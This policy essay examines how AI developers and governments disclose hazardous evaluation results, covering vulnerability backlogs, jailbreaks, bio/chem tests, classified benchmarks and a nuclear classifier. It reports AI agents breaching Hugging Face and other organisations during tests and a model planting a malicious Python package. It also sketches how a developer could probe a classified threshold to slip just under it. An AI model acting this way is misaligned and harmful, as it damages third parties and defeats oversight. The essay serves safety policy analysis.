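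A strict disclosure deadline is therefore unlikely to hold with this backlog. In June, VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past its 90-day limit, and that 168 more would reach the limit within a month. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, and publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws to keep a promise would be reckless. But every exception weakens the pressure that a deadline is supposed to create. The shorter limits for 2027 make sense if attackers will soon have models that find the same flaws, though their main effect on overstretched volunteers will be more missed deadlines.

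Having more people write fixes would help more than changing the deadline. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have put money and engineers into the Lightwell project, which has fixed over 400 flaws in widely used Java software since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). Lightwell's most tailored service adapts fixes to the older versions a customer still runs, but it is only available to selected business customers.

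### The US government's clearinghouse

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the help of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse is meant to stop different teams from scanning the same software, to find and confirm vulnerabilities, and to decide which ones people should fix first. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes the order as a response to new models, Mythos Preview in particular. The order also calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.

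The White House (2026) launched a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats, called Gold Eagle, in July. The Treasury manages the programme, and outsiders submit reports through a platform that officials developed with Carnegie Mellon University (CyberScoop, *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, 2026). An official told CNN that engineers from industry and government would sort the reports and fix the flaws, but the White House would not name the companies involved (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026).

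Participation is voluntary. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told the Treasury Secretary that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. The clearinghouse also can't order a company to fix anything. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. That would be useful, since the maintainers in the invented example would have fixed the 260 worst flaws after 90 days, even though 740 would still be open.

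A shared collection of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target for thieves. At the launch, the government had not explained how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A company might also worry that the NSA, which breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, would use a reported flaw in its own operations before anyone fixes it. The order contains no rule about whether an agency may do this.

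### Weaknesses in a model's safeguards

Evaluators also look for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to give help that it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. Other people could use a jailbreak immediately, as they could a zero-day, but coordinated disclosure is poorly suited to jailbreaks.

A software flaw is usually a specific mistake that the right fix removes. But a model learns to refuse during training, so a developer that trains it to resist one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working. Developers therefore also filter the model's inputs and outputs, but an attacker can look for ways around the filters. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes a universal jailbreak that American and British government testers found in Anthropic's safeguards in 2025. It was serious enough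 that Anthropic rebuilt the whole safeguard system instead of patching it.

The same article describes a case at OpenAI that involved both kinds of weakness. Testers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found two flaws in the software around an OpenAI agent, a model that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but the testers combined them with a known way of hijacking a model and took over another user's agent about half the time. A company can patch software flaws like these and then describe them. It is much harder to be sure that a model will resist every form of hijacking, so a complete account of an attack may still help attackers after the patch.

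Software normally has an owner who can receive a report of a flaw and fix it. A jailbreak, however, may also work on other companies' models, so publishing the method after the first company has responded could expose the rest. The finder could warn the other large developers privately, for example through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but that would not protect models that people have already downloaded. Publication may never become safe, which also makes a cryptographic commitment less useful, because the finder may never be able to reveal the finding behind it.

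For these reasons, evaluators often report that a weakness exists and how much effort it took to find, but not the method. Suppose a team needed three hours to find a universal jailbreak in one version of a model and 60 hours in the next. Readers would learn that the safeguards had improved a great deal and that a determined team could still defeat them, while an attacker would learn little except that persistence can work.

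That number is easy to misread without context. Government testers may have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI, for example, gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. A team with that much help might succeed in 60 hours where an outsider would need months. On the other hand, thousands of users trying for a few minutes each could find something that a small team missed. A useful report would therefore give the testers' skills, their access, the time they spent, and the range of requests on which the jailbreak worked, none of which reveals the method.

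Withholding the method prevents independent researchers from confirming that the developer has fixed the problem. It also prevents smaller developers outside the private networks from checking whether their own models have the same problem. The developer can partly make up for the lack of independent confirmation by letting the original testers try again after the repair and publish whether they succeeded.

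### Organisations harmed during a test

Some tests in 2026 harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that METR later investigated. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

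An organisation in this position has a strong claim to confidentiality. The weakness that let the model in may still be open, so naming the organisation could invite a second attack. Its files may contain personal information about customers or staff. It may also need time to find out what happened and to warn the people affected. The developer should immediately tell the organisation everything, including what the model read, copied or changed, and let it choose when to identify itself.

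The confidentiality exists to protect the victim, but the developer has its own reasons for wanting silence. The developer can disclose, without identifying anyone, how many organisations its models entered, why the test was able to reach real systems, how long the problem went unnoticed, and what it has changed. A developer that cites the victim's privacy as a reason to withhold these facts is protecting itself.

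Sometimes the developer can't find everyone who needs a warning. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. If a developer can't identify the owners of such systems, a public notice with the package's name may be the only way to reach them. Anyone who downloaded the package can then check their own machines, and the name is of little use to an attacker once the library has removed the package.

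## Biological and chemical misuse pathways

Because evaluators can't build a biological or chemical weapon to see how much a model helps, experts break the misuse pathway, the route to such a weapon, into steps. They judge which steps would stop most people and write questions about those. The model's answers suggest how much uplift it gives, meaning how much it raises someone's chance of success. Tests for nuclear misuse work in a similar way, but governments classify much of the knowledge they rely on.

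### What an attacker could learn from the test material

A full set of test questions is hazardous even without the answers. A novice doesn't know which parts of the work are difficult and may waste months on one that doesn't matter. They could learn from the questions where specialists expect them to fail. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that evaluators share fully specified threat models, which describe the kind of attack a test concerns, only within trusted networks, and keep those with the gravest consequences mostly private. It also suggests that evaluators publish one sample question with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed.

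The expert answer key is more dangerous than the questions. Websites and AI models offer both good and bad advice about laboratory work, and beginners often can't tell them apart. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a laboratory trial with novices, suggested that they may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer. An answer key removes that problem, as does a transcript in which an expert has marked the model's help as correct. Anyone might get the same help by asking the same model, but they wouldn't know that it was right.

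A model's scores on each step of a misuse pathway can narrow an attacker's search, as scores by type of attack can in hacking tests. They also show which steps would need a trained accomplice. An overall score is much less useful for this. Scores by step lose their value fairly quickly because the next model will have different strengths, but a correct answer key remains useful to an attacker for longer.

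### Why waiting doesn't make release safe

A misuse pathway depends on how cells and chemicals behave, so nobody can patch it like a software flaw. Better safeguards may stop the developer's model from helping, but someone who already has the test transcript doesn't need the model.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators could share a specific model vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A time limit makes some sense for a trick that defeats one model's safeguards, since the developer may have withdrawn the model by then, but little sense for the help that the model gave once the safeguards were down. That help will be just as correct a year later, and it can become more dangerous because a beginner may by then have a better model to explain the difficult parts.

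Delaying publication can still be useful if people spend the time on defences. A vaccine or tighter control of a key material could make a pathway much less dangerous, and some withheld findings could then be published. Publication should depend on whether the defence exists and has reached the people who need it, so nobody can set a date in advance, and some pathways may never have a good enough defence.

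### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Biologists argued over this kind of finding long before anyone tested AI models for it. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's sent one to *Nature*.

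In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Many flu researchers objected, arguing that if health workers and other scientists knew the mutations, health workers could watch for them in wild viruses and scientists could check whether existing vaccines would work.

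The obvious compromise was to publish redacted papers and send the full versions to people with a good reason to read them. But no system existed for deciding who qualified, and nobody managed to set one up in time. Partly for that reason, participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board considered revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

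There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper. This only weakly supports the decision, because the feared disaster was unlikely even if the decision was wrong. The clearer lesson is that redaction was realistic only if a channel existed for sharing the full details, and by the time the papers were written it was too late to build one.

### Managed access for AI-designed proteins

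Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues made those arrangements before publishing *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and the team examined whether AI could defeat this screening. A protein design tool can rewrite a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and possibly its harmful effect, stays the same. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the team generated DNA codes for more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the screening software didn't consistently catch them. The team worked on computers and did not make the proteins, so it could only predict which variants would be harmful.

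Unlike a misuse pathway, this weakness had a partial fix. The researchers worked on it with makers of screening software before publishing, but WBHM reports that the improved software still missed a small fraction of the variants. Some DNA companies might also be slow to update their software or might not screen orders at all. A related report by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describes DNA synthesis as a key choke point between a protein design and the physical protein. Publishing designs that get past screening would weaken one of the few checks at that point.

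The paper therefore describes the weakness and how well the fix works, but leaves out the sensitive data and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds that material. According to a 2025 description by Microsoft, which led the study, researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The material is tiered by hazard, so someone who needs only a low-risk summary doesn't also get the software. The arrangement also provides for releasing the material if the risk subsides, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

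This is a real improvement on 2012, though the committee has a lot of discretion. A critic who wants the data to challenge the paper must apply to IBBIS, which contributed to the study. Experts also disagree about what needs this treatment. The US National Academies quote James Diggans, one of the paper's authors, as wanting "more formal norms" for deciding what is a significant information hazard.

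In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes similar controls for the design tools themselves. These would address a gap in the *Science* arrangement, because a skilled person with an unrestricted tool could generate new variants without applying for access to the old ones.

### What a developer can report without printing the test

Most AI evaluations have no equivalent of IBBIS, and most readers of a system card would not qualify for access, so they depend on what the developer can say in public. STREAM is the most detailed attempt to specify what that is for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues published this reporting standard in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 criteria in six groups, although some apply only to certain kinds of test.

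| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The attacker and ability in question, what the scores would show, a sample question and answer | Major parts of the sample |
| Construction and marking | 9 | Number and type of questions, who wrote and checked the answers, how far markers agreed | Parts of an automated marker's prompt, details that identify human markers |
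| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits | Ways around the safeguards, if a third party has them |
| Model's performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions | No specific exception |
| Comparison | 5 | How people performed, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it | No specific exception |
| Interpretation | 5 | Overall risk, what would have changed the conclusion, a forecast, time for review, disagreements | Sensitive parts of a disagreement |

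A reviewer gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. A developer can leave out hazardous details without losing points, even where the table shows no specific exception, if it gives them to an independent body such as a government AI institute. That body then provides a statement about them for the developer's report.

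Their invented sample question shows how much readers can learn from a redacted question. It asks for a way to modify a pathogen, and the redactions hide the pathogen, the property to change and about a thousand words of the answer. Readers can still see that the model had to write a long, specific laboratory procedure, which is much harder than picking one of four options. The developer also says that the question was about average in difficulty and typical in its level of detail. Without that statement, a developer could make the test look demanding by choosing an unusually hard question.

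Many of the items in STREAM are useless to an attacker. A developer can safely report that two independent experts checked the answers, that the safety team had two weeks to consider the results, or that three of its eight members disagreed with the conclusion. It can also safely report a threshold that it registered with a third party before the test. Information hazards are a poor reason for leaving these out.

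STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a complete account of a badly designed test can get full marks. Even the exemplary text that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for an imaginary developer relies on evidence readers can't see. The developer cites internal tests of 12 threat scenarios as important support for its risk rating, then says it can't describe them in detail. Readers of a report like that would still have to take part of the conclusion on trust, but they would know how much, which is useful.

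### A laboratory trial with harmless stand-ins

Researchers can also publish more if they design the test to contain little dangerous material. Hong and colleagues did this in their trial. The trial also addressed a weakness of written questions, which is that a model may answer them well and still be of little use to a beginner working in a laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques or told them which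 materials to choose. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that might have blocked some of the help.

The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The rest of the paper makes this result less reassuring. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with a slight hindrance or considerable help. Someone who saw only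 the two headline percentages might conclude that the models gave no uplift, which the trial did not establish.

Hong and colleagues could publish all of this because they had designed the trial around a virus that doesn't cause disease, harmless bacteria, and tasks whose materials did not fit together into one procedure. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on the board. The paper sets out the tasks, the criteria for success and the results for each step, and the researchers also released their analysis plan and code. The results for each step concern techniques that ordinary biology students learn, though such results would be sensitive in a test on a real weapon.

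The clearest omission is the participants' conversations with the models. The researchers recorded them, but the paper's statements on data and code do not list them among the released material or explain their absence. There are good reasons to withhold two months of questions from private individuals to models without filters. However, Hong and colleagues think that participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have, and outsiders would need the conversations to judge whether better prompts would have helped. The paper does give summary figures, such as an average of 23 prompts a day and the 40% of the AI group who never uploaded an image for the model to analyse.

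Harmless stand-ins also make the evidence less direct because, as McCaslin and colleagues warn, a benign substitute may not perfectly imitate the dangerous task. Hong and colleagues also left obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory out of their trial, and they caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested are now more than a year old. The trial is a good example of how to publish this kind of test, but it is weak evidence about what current models can do for a determined attacker.

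### Keeping questions out of training data

Published test questions can enter training data, which is a reason to keep even harmless ones secret. A recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test of 500 real problems from public software projects that developers had long used to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the test was no longer a good measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A new model might therefore score higher than an old one because it had memorised more of the solutions.

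In a test for dangerous abilities, this kind of contamination could mislead in either direction. A model that had memorised the answers would look more dangerous than it was, and the developer might restrict it unnecessarily. A developer could also train its model to avoid the answers to a public set of questions, which would lower the score even though the model might still help with closely related problems outside the set. The second error is worse, because the developer could release a dangerous model and cite the low score as evidence of safety.

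A private set of questions makes both errors less likely, as long as it stays private. An outside evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers to run the test, so it needs the developer to agree not to keep them or train on them.

### Checking questions that outsiders cannot read

Critics of secret questions reply that nobody outside can check them for mistakes, and they can cite the same audit. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Software developers had reviewed these problems for OpenAI in 2024 to remove unfair ones, and the problems had been public ever since. A private biology test that only a few people have read could easily contain as many errors.

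McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models' scores on several public biology tests have levelled off well below 100%, which suggests mistakes in the questions or answers.

Mistakes in an answer key tend to make a capable model look safer than it is. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model knows the right answer to 64 of 100 questions, but the key is wrong for one question in ten, the model will score about 58 and the developer will wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. The error partly cancels out only if the developer set the threshold by giving people the same test, because the faulty key would then have lowered their scores too.

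Defenders of secret questions reasonably argue that a private test can still be checked. Under STREAM, a developer reports who wrote the answer key, whether other experts reviewed it, and what happened to ambiguous questions. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that evaluators may sometimes share private question sets with other developers through trusted networks. If the questions are harmless, the evaluator can also publish an old set after replacing it, so that outsiders can look for mistakes in past results. This won't work for hazardous questions, because they remain hazardous after they are replaced.

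Expert review before a test is used is not enough, since SWE-bench Verified had that and still contained dozens of faulty problems. OpenAI found them in an audit by rechecking the problems that models kept failing. The owner of a private test can do the same, so the audit doesn't show that tests need to be published to be corrected. But a developer has little reason to look for faults, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test supports its plans to release the model. It would be better for outside experts with access to the questions to recheck the ones that strong models fail. They could then publish how many were faulty and how much the corrections changed the score, without revealing any questions.

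## Tests that use classified information

If a test's questions contain government secrets, only people with a security clearance and a work-related need may read them. Few people at an AI company are likely to qualify, so the company may be unable to read a test that its model has failed. By contrast, the owner of a private biology test can show the questions to any outside expert it trusts.

### How a test becomes classified

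If government physicists tested whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, their questions would reveal the hardest steps and their marks would show which answers were right, as with a biology test. Those marks could reveal a government secret even if the model had pieced its answer together from public sources. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, prohibit people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets they see in public, because their comments can do greater damage.

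A test can also be secret because it is based on intelligence about a threat. If intelligence officers know that a foreign group is stuck on a particular step, testers may ask a model about that step. If the questions were published, the group could learn that someone was watching it.

Tests of hacking ability raise another problem because a government may want to use the ability itself. If a published result showed that a model could break into a certain type of equipment, the owners would secure it, and an intelligence agency could lose its own access. Keeping the result secret for this reason protects the agency's operations but leaves everyone who relies on the equipment vulnerable to attack.

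### Harmless details that add up to a secret

A test can become classified even if every question in it is public knowledge. US nuclear rules recognise two ways this can happen. One is classification by association, in which a few different facts become secret when combined. For example, a reader might learn from one document which step of weapon-making a test covered, and from another that the model's score alarmed officials. The reader would then know which step the model could help with.

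Classification by compilation applies when a large number of similar items become sensitive because of how they were selected or arranged, or because the collection is so complete. A set of 200 textbook questions could qualify if weapons designers had picked them from thousands, since the selection would show what matters. Redaction doesn't work well on such a document because no single passage is the secret, so officials never mark individual passages as secret or harmless.

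Sometimes one harmless item is enough for a skilled reader. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Warren cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The standard estimate needs only the density of the air (ρ), the radius of the fireball (R) and the time since detonation (t):

E ≈ ρR⁵ / t²

A test score alone can also inform an adversary. A foreign weapons programme might have five answers from a public model and need all of them to be right. If it assumes that the model is right half the time and that its mistakes are independent, it would estimate the chance that all five are right at 0.5^5, or about 3%. If government physicists then publish a score of 90% on similar questions, that estimate rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. The programme now has a reason to act on the answers, even though it has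 received no new technical information.

An agency could compromise by publishing a wide band for a model's score. There is a precedent in the rules for US nuclear tests, under which a test's yield range, such as 20–150 kilotons, is presumed unclassified, while the specific yields of weapons are presumed secret. A score reported as "above 50%" would warn the public that the model has dangerous knowledge, but would give people much less reason to trust its answers than "90%" would.

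### Restricted Data

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most American secrets, including those about hacking. Under it, information becomes secret when an official decides that it needs protection. Nuclear secrets have their own category, Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. This category covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

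Under the eCFR's definitions, new information of this kind is presumed classified until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides whether it is, so it can be secret from the moment someone creates it. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, traces this idea to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and treated all atomic-energy information as "born classified".

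Restricted Data can include privately produced information. If a company's model wrote out a plausible nuclear weapon design during a test, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify it, even if no government employee was involved. They would have to do so in writing, and the department would have to publish a notice, which could omit the details. The rules also require anyone who wants to publish material that may contain Restricted Data to have the department review it first. A company without weapons experts would struggle to tell when a transcript needed review.

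The rules also bar officials from classifying nuclear information to hide mistakes or lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Officials must consider whether publication would benefit public discussion, and they can't classify new information if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. When it is important to tell the public as much as possible, they should put the classified information in a separate addendum. An agency could use the same format for an AI test report.

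### The *Progressive* case

The government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article that explained the hydrogen bomb, and the case tested whether the law could keep information secret when a private person had put it together. The magazine sent the article, by Howard Morland, to the Energy Department in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, arguing that the material was already public.

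On 26 March, Warren temporarily barred publication. He accepted that some of the information had appeared in scattered sources, but found that nobody had published such a full and accurate account. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the account alone, since that also requires a large industry, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work.

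The judge justified the ban by a "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, which people could later recover, whereas wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. This argument is powerful, but it would justify secrecy in almost any case where someone can describe a catastrophe, unless the judge also considers how likely the catastrophe is.

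The ban also made it hard for the magazine to defend itself. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979) that he could not confirm or deny what other publications had printed, so he had trouble explaining to the public what the case was about.

In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the subject, and the government dropped its case a day later. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that the magazine published its article in November. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reports that energy officials suspected sympathetic scientists at government laboratories of helping the writers, but the writers insisted that they had used public information. No higher court decided whether the ban was lawful.

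If the writers were telling the truth, the secret was safe only until someone made the effort to assemble it. Warren had stressed that this took skill, including knowing which facts were relevant and which questions to ask. An AI model could give many people some of that skill, which is a good reason to test for it and also a reason to keep the results secret if the model has it.

### A nuclear classifier built without the secrets

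Anthropic could not judge alone whether its Claude models could help with nuclear weapons, so in April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two organisations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and concerning ones.

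NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous help from Claude in a secure environment. They used what they learned to write a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They worded the list so that they could legally share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier. Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations, so it generated artificial ones, using examples from the agency as a guide. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

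In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations in a preliminary test and never flagged a harmless one. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the conversations correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

Anthropic did not state what share of the test prompts were concerning, but these figures imply that it was about 73%. The classifier's only errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 0.73. Concerning prompts are rare in real use, so the classifier's 96.2% accuracy on this test is a poor guide to its accuracy in practice.

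The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. Even a much lower rate would matter in real use. If 100 of a million conversations are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will catch about 95 of the dangerous conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

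Anthropic found false alarms after it began using the classifier. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the staff were deliberately using concerning prompts, which a spy would try to avoid.

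Anthropic has not published the warning signs or the share of conversations that the classifier monitors. Publishing the signs would help people evade the classifier. The most important omission is what the NNSA found in its year of testing. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. But the *Progressive* case suggests that a model might assemble a secret from public facts. Outsiders can't tell whether Claude has done so, because the evidence is in the unpublished results.

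### Testing in classified settings

The NNSA is one of several US agencies with secret knowledge that is useful for testing AI models. In November 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring these agencies together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. They work together to develop tests and to attack AI models, in fields that include nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats.

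On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing in classified environments and let the government evaluate models before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

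If the model runs on a system approved for classified information, testers don't have to send secret questions to the company's ordinary servers, and the questions and answers can stay with the government. But the developer has to trust the government to protect its model, and can't read the logs to see what went wrong.

### The classified benchmark of June 2026

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a more formal process, but only for hacking ability. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models and to set a threshold. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.

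The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the 30 days as the period before public release, but the order's wording puts them before the release to trusted partners. If a developer planned to give a model to trusted partners on 31 March, government access could begin on 1 March, and the public might not get the model until well after 31 March.

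During this period, the developer's model is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which the order does not define. The agencies were expected to define them in the framework, which they have finished but the White House has not published. Developers can choose whether to take part, and the order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

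The order is vaguer about what test results developers receive. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and have no duty to tell the public anything. The only decision the order clearly gives the Director of the NSA is which models are covered. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office says the director decides when sharing is appropriate, which is a possible reading of the order. The Next Web reports that the threshold for covering a model is classified and that developers learn it only "as appropriate".

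### What a developer can do with a verdict

If the NSA tells a developer only that its model is covered, the developer can delay the release, restrict who uses the model, strengthen its filters against hacking in general, or run more of its own tests. But it doesn't know which skill caused the model to be covered, so it can't target that skill with a fix or be sure that a fix has worked.

The developer could try to find out which skill put the model over the limit by submitting altered versions. In a hypothetical example, the benchmark tests five skills and the model exceeds the limit on only one. The developer retrains the model to weaken two of the skills and submits it again. If the model is no longer covered, the problem was one of those two skills; otherwise it was one of the other three. Identifying the skill would take up to three submissions, or about three months if each took 30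 days and the retraining worked every time.

The NSA would have a good reason to refuse, because a developer who could submit many versions of a model could work out roughly where the threshold is and then build one that falls just short of it. Even one verdict per model reveals a little. If a model that scores 60% on a public hacking test isn't covered and a similar model that scores 70% is, the threshold probably lies between them.

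The government can choose how much to tell a developer, and each choice has a different cost.

| What the government shares | What the developer can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Delay, restrict access, strengthen safeguards generally | No way to aim or check a repair |
| The skill that caused concern | Retrain the model and filter requests for that skill | Reveals what the government considers dangerous |
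| Warning signs written for release | Build and test a specific filter | The agency must spend time writing and checking them |
| Full results, to cleared staff only | Find the cause of the failure | Cleared staff may be unable to explain the repair to colleagues |

Giving some of the developer's staff security clearances is only a partial solution. A cleared engineer could read the questions and see exactly how the model failed. But she could not describe the failure to uncleared colleagues, put the questions into the company's ordinary test software, or write a filter whose contents would plainly reveal the secret it is meant to protect. If a colleague guessed the weakness from public information, she might have to stay silent, and she certainly would if the guess involved suspected nuclear secrets.

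She could pass on anything the agency had cleared for release. She could also recommend a delay without giving the reason, but her managers would then have to make an expensive decision on trust. If the information was nuclear, she could also challenge its classification. The rules encourage such challenges, forbid retaliation and require a first response within 60 days, but that is twice as long as the government's maximum period of early access to a model.

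The NNSA's list of warning signs is a better model than a verdict alone because the list revealed no classified information but still gave engineers without security clearances something they could use.

### The case for the classified process

The government has strong reasons to classify at least part of its benchmark. The NSA knows things about attacks and targets that no private tester knows, and it can use that knowledge in the questions only if they stay secret. Secret questions are also less likely to leak into training data. Developers may be more willing to hand over unreleased models if the results stay confidential. Senator Mark Warner supports having the NSA lead such tests, and the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the May agreements with CAISI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

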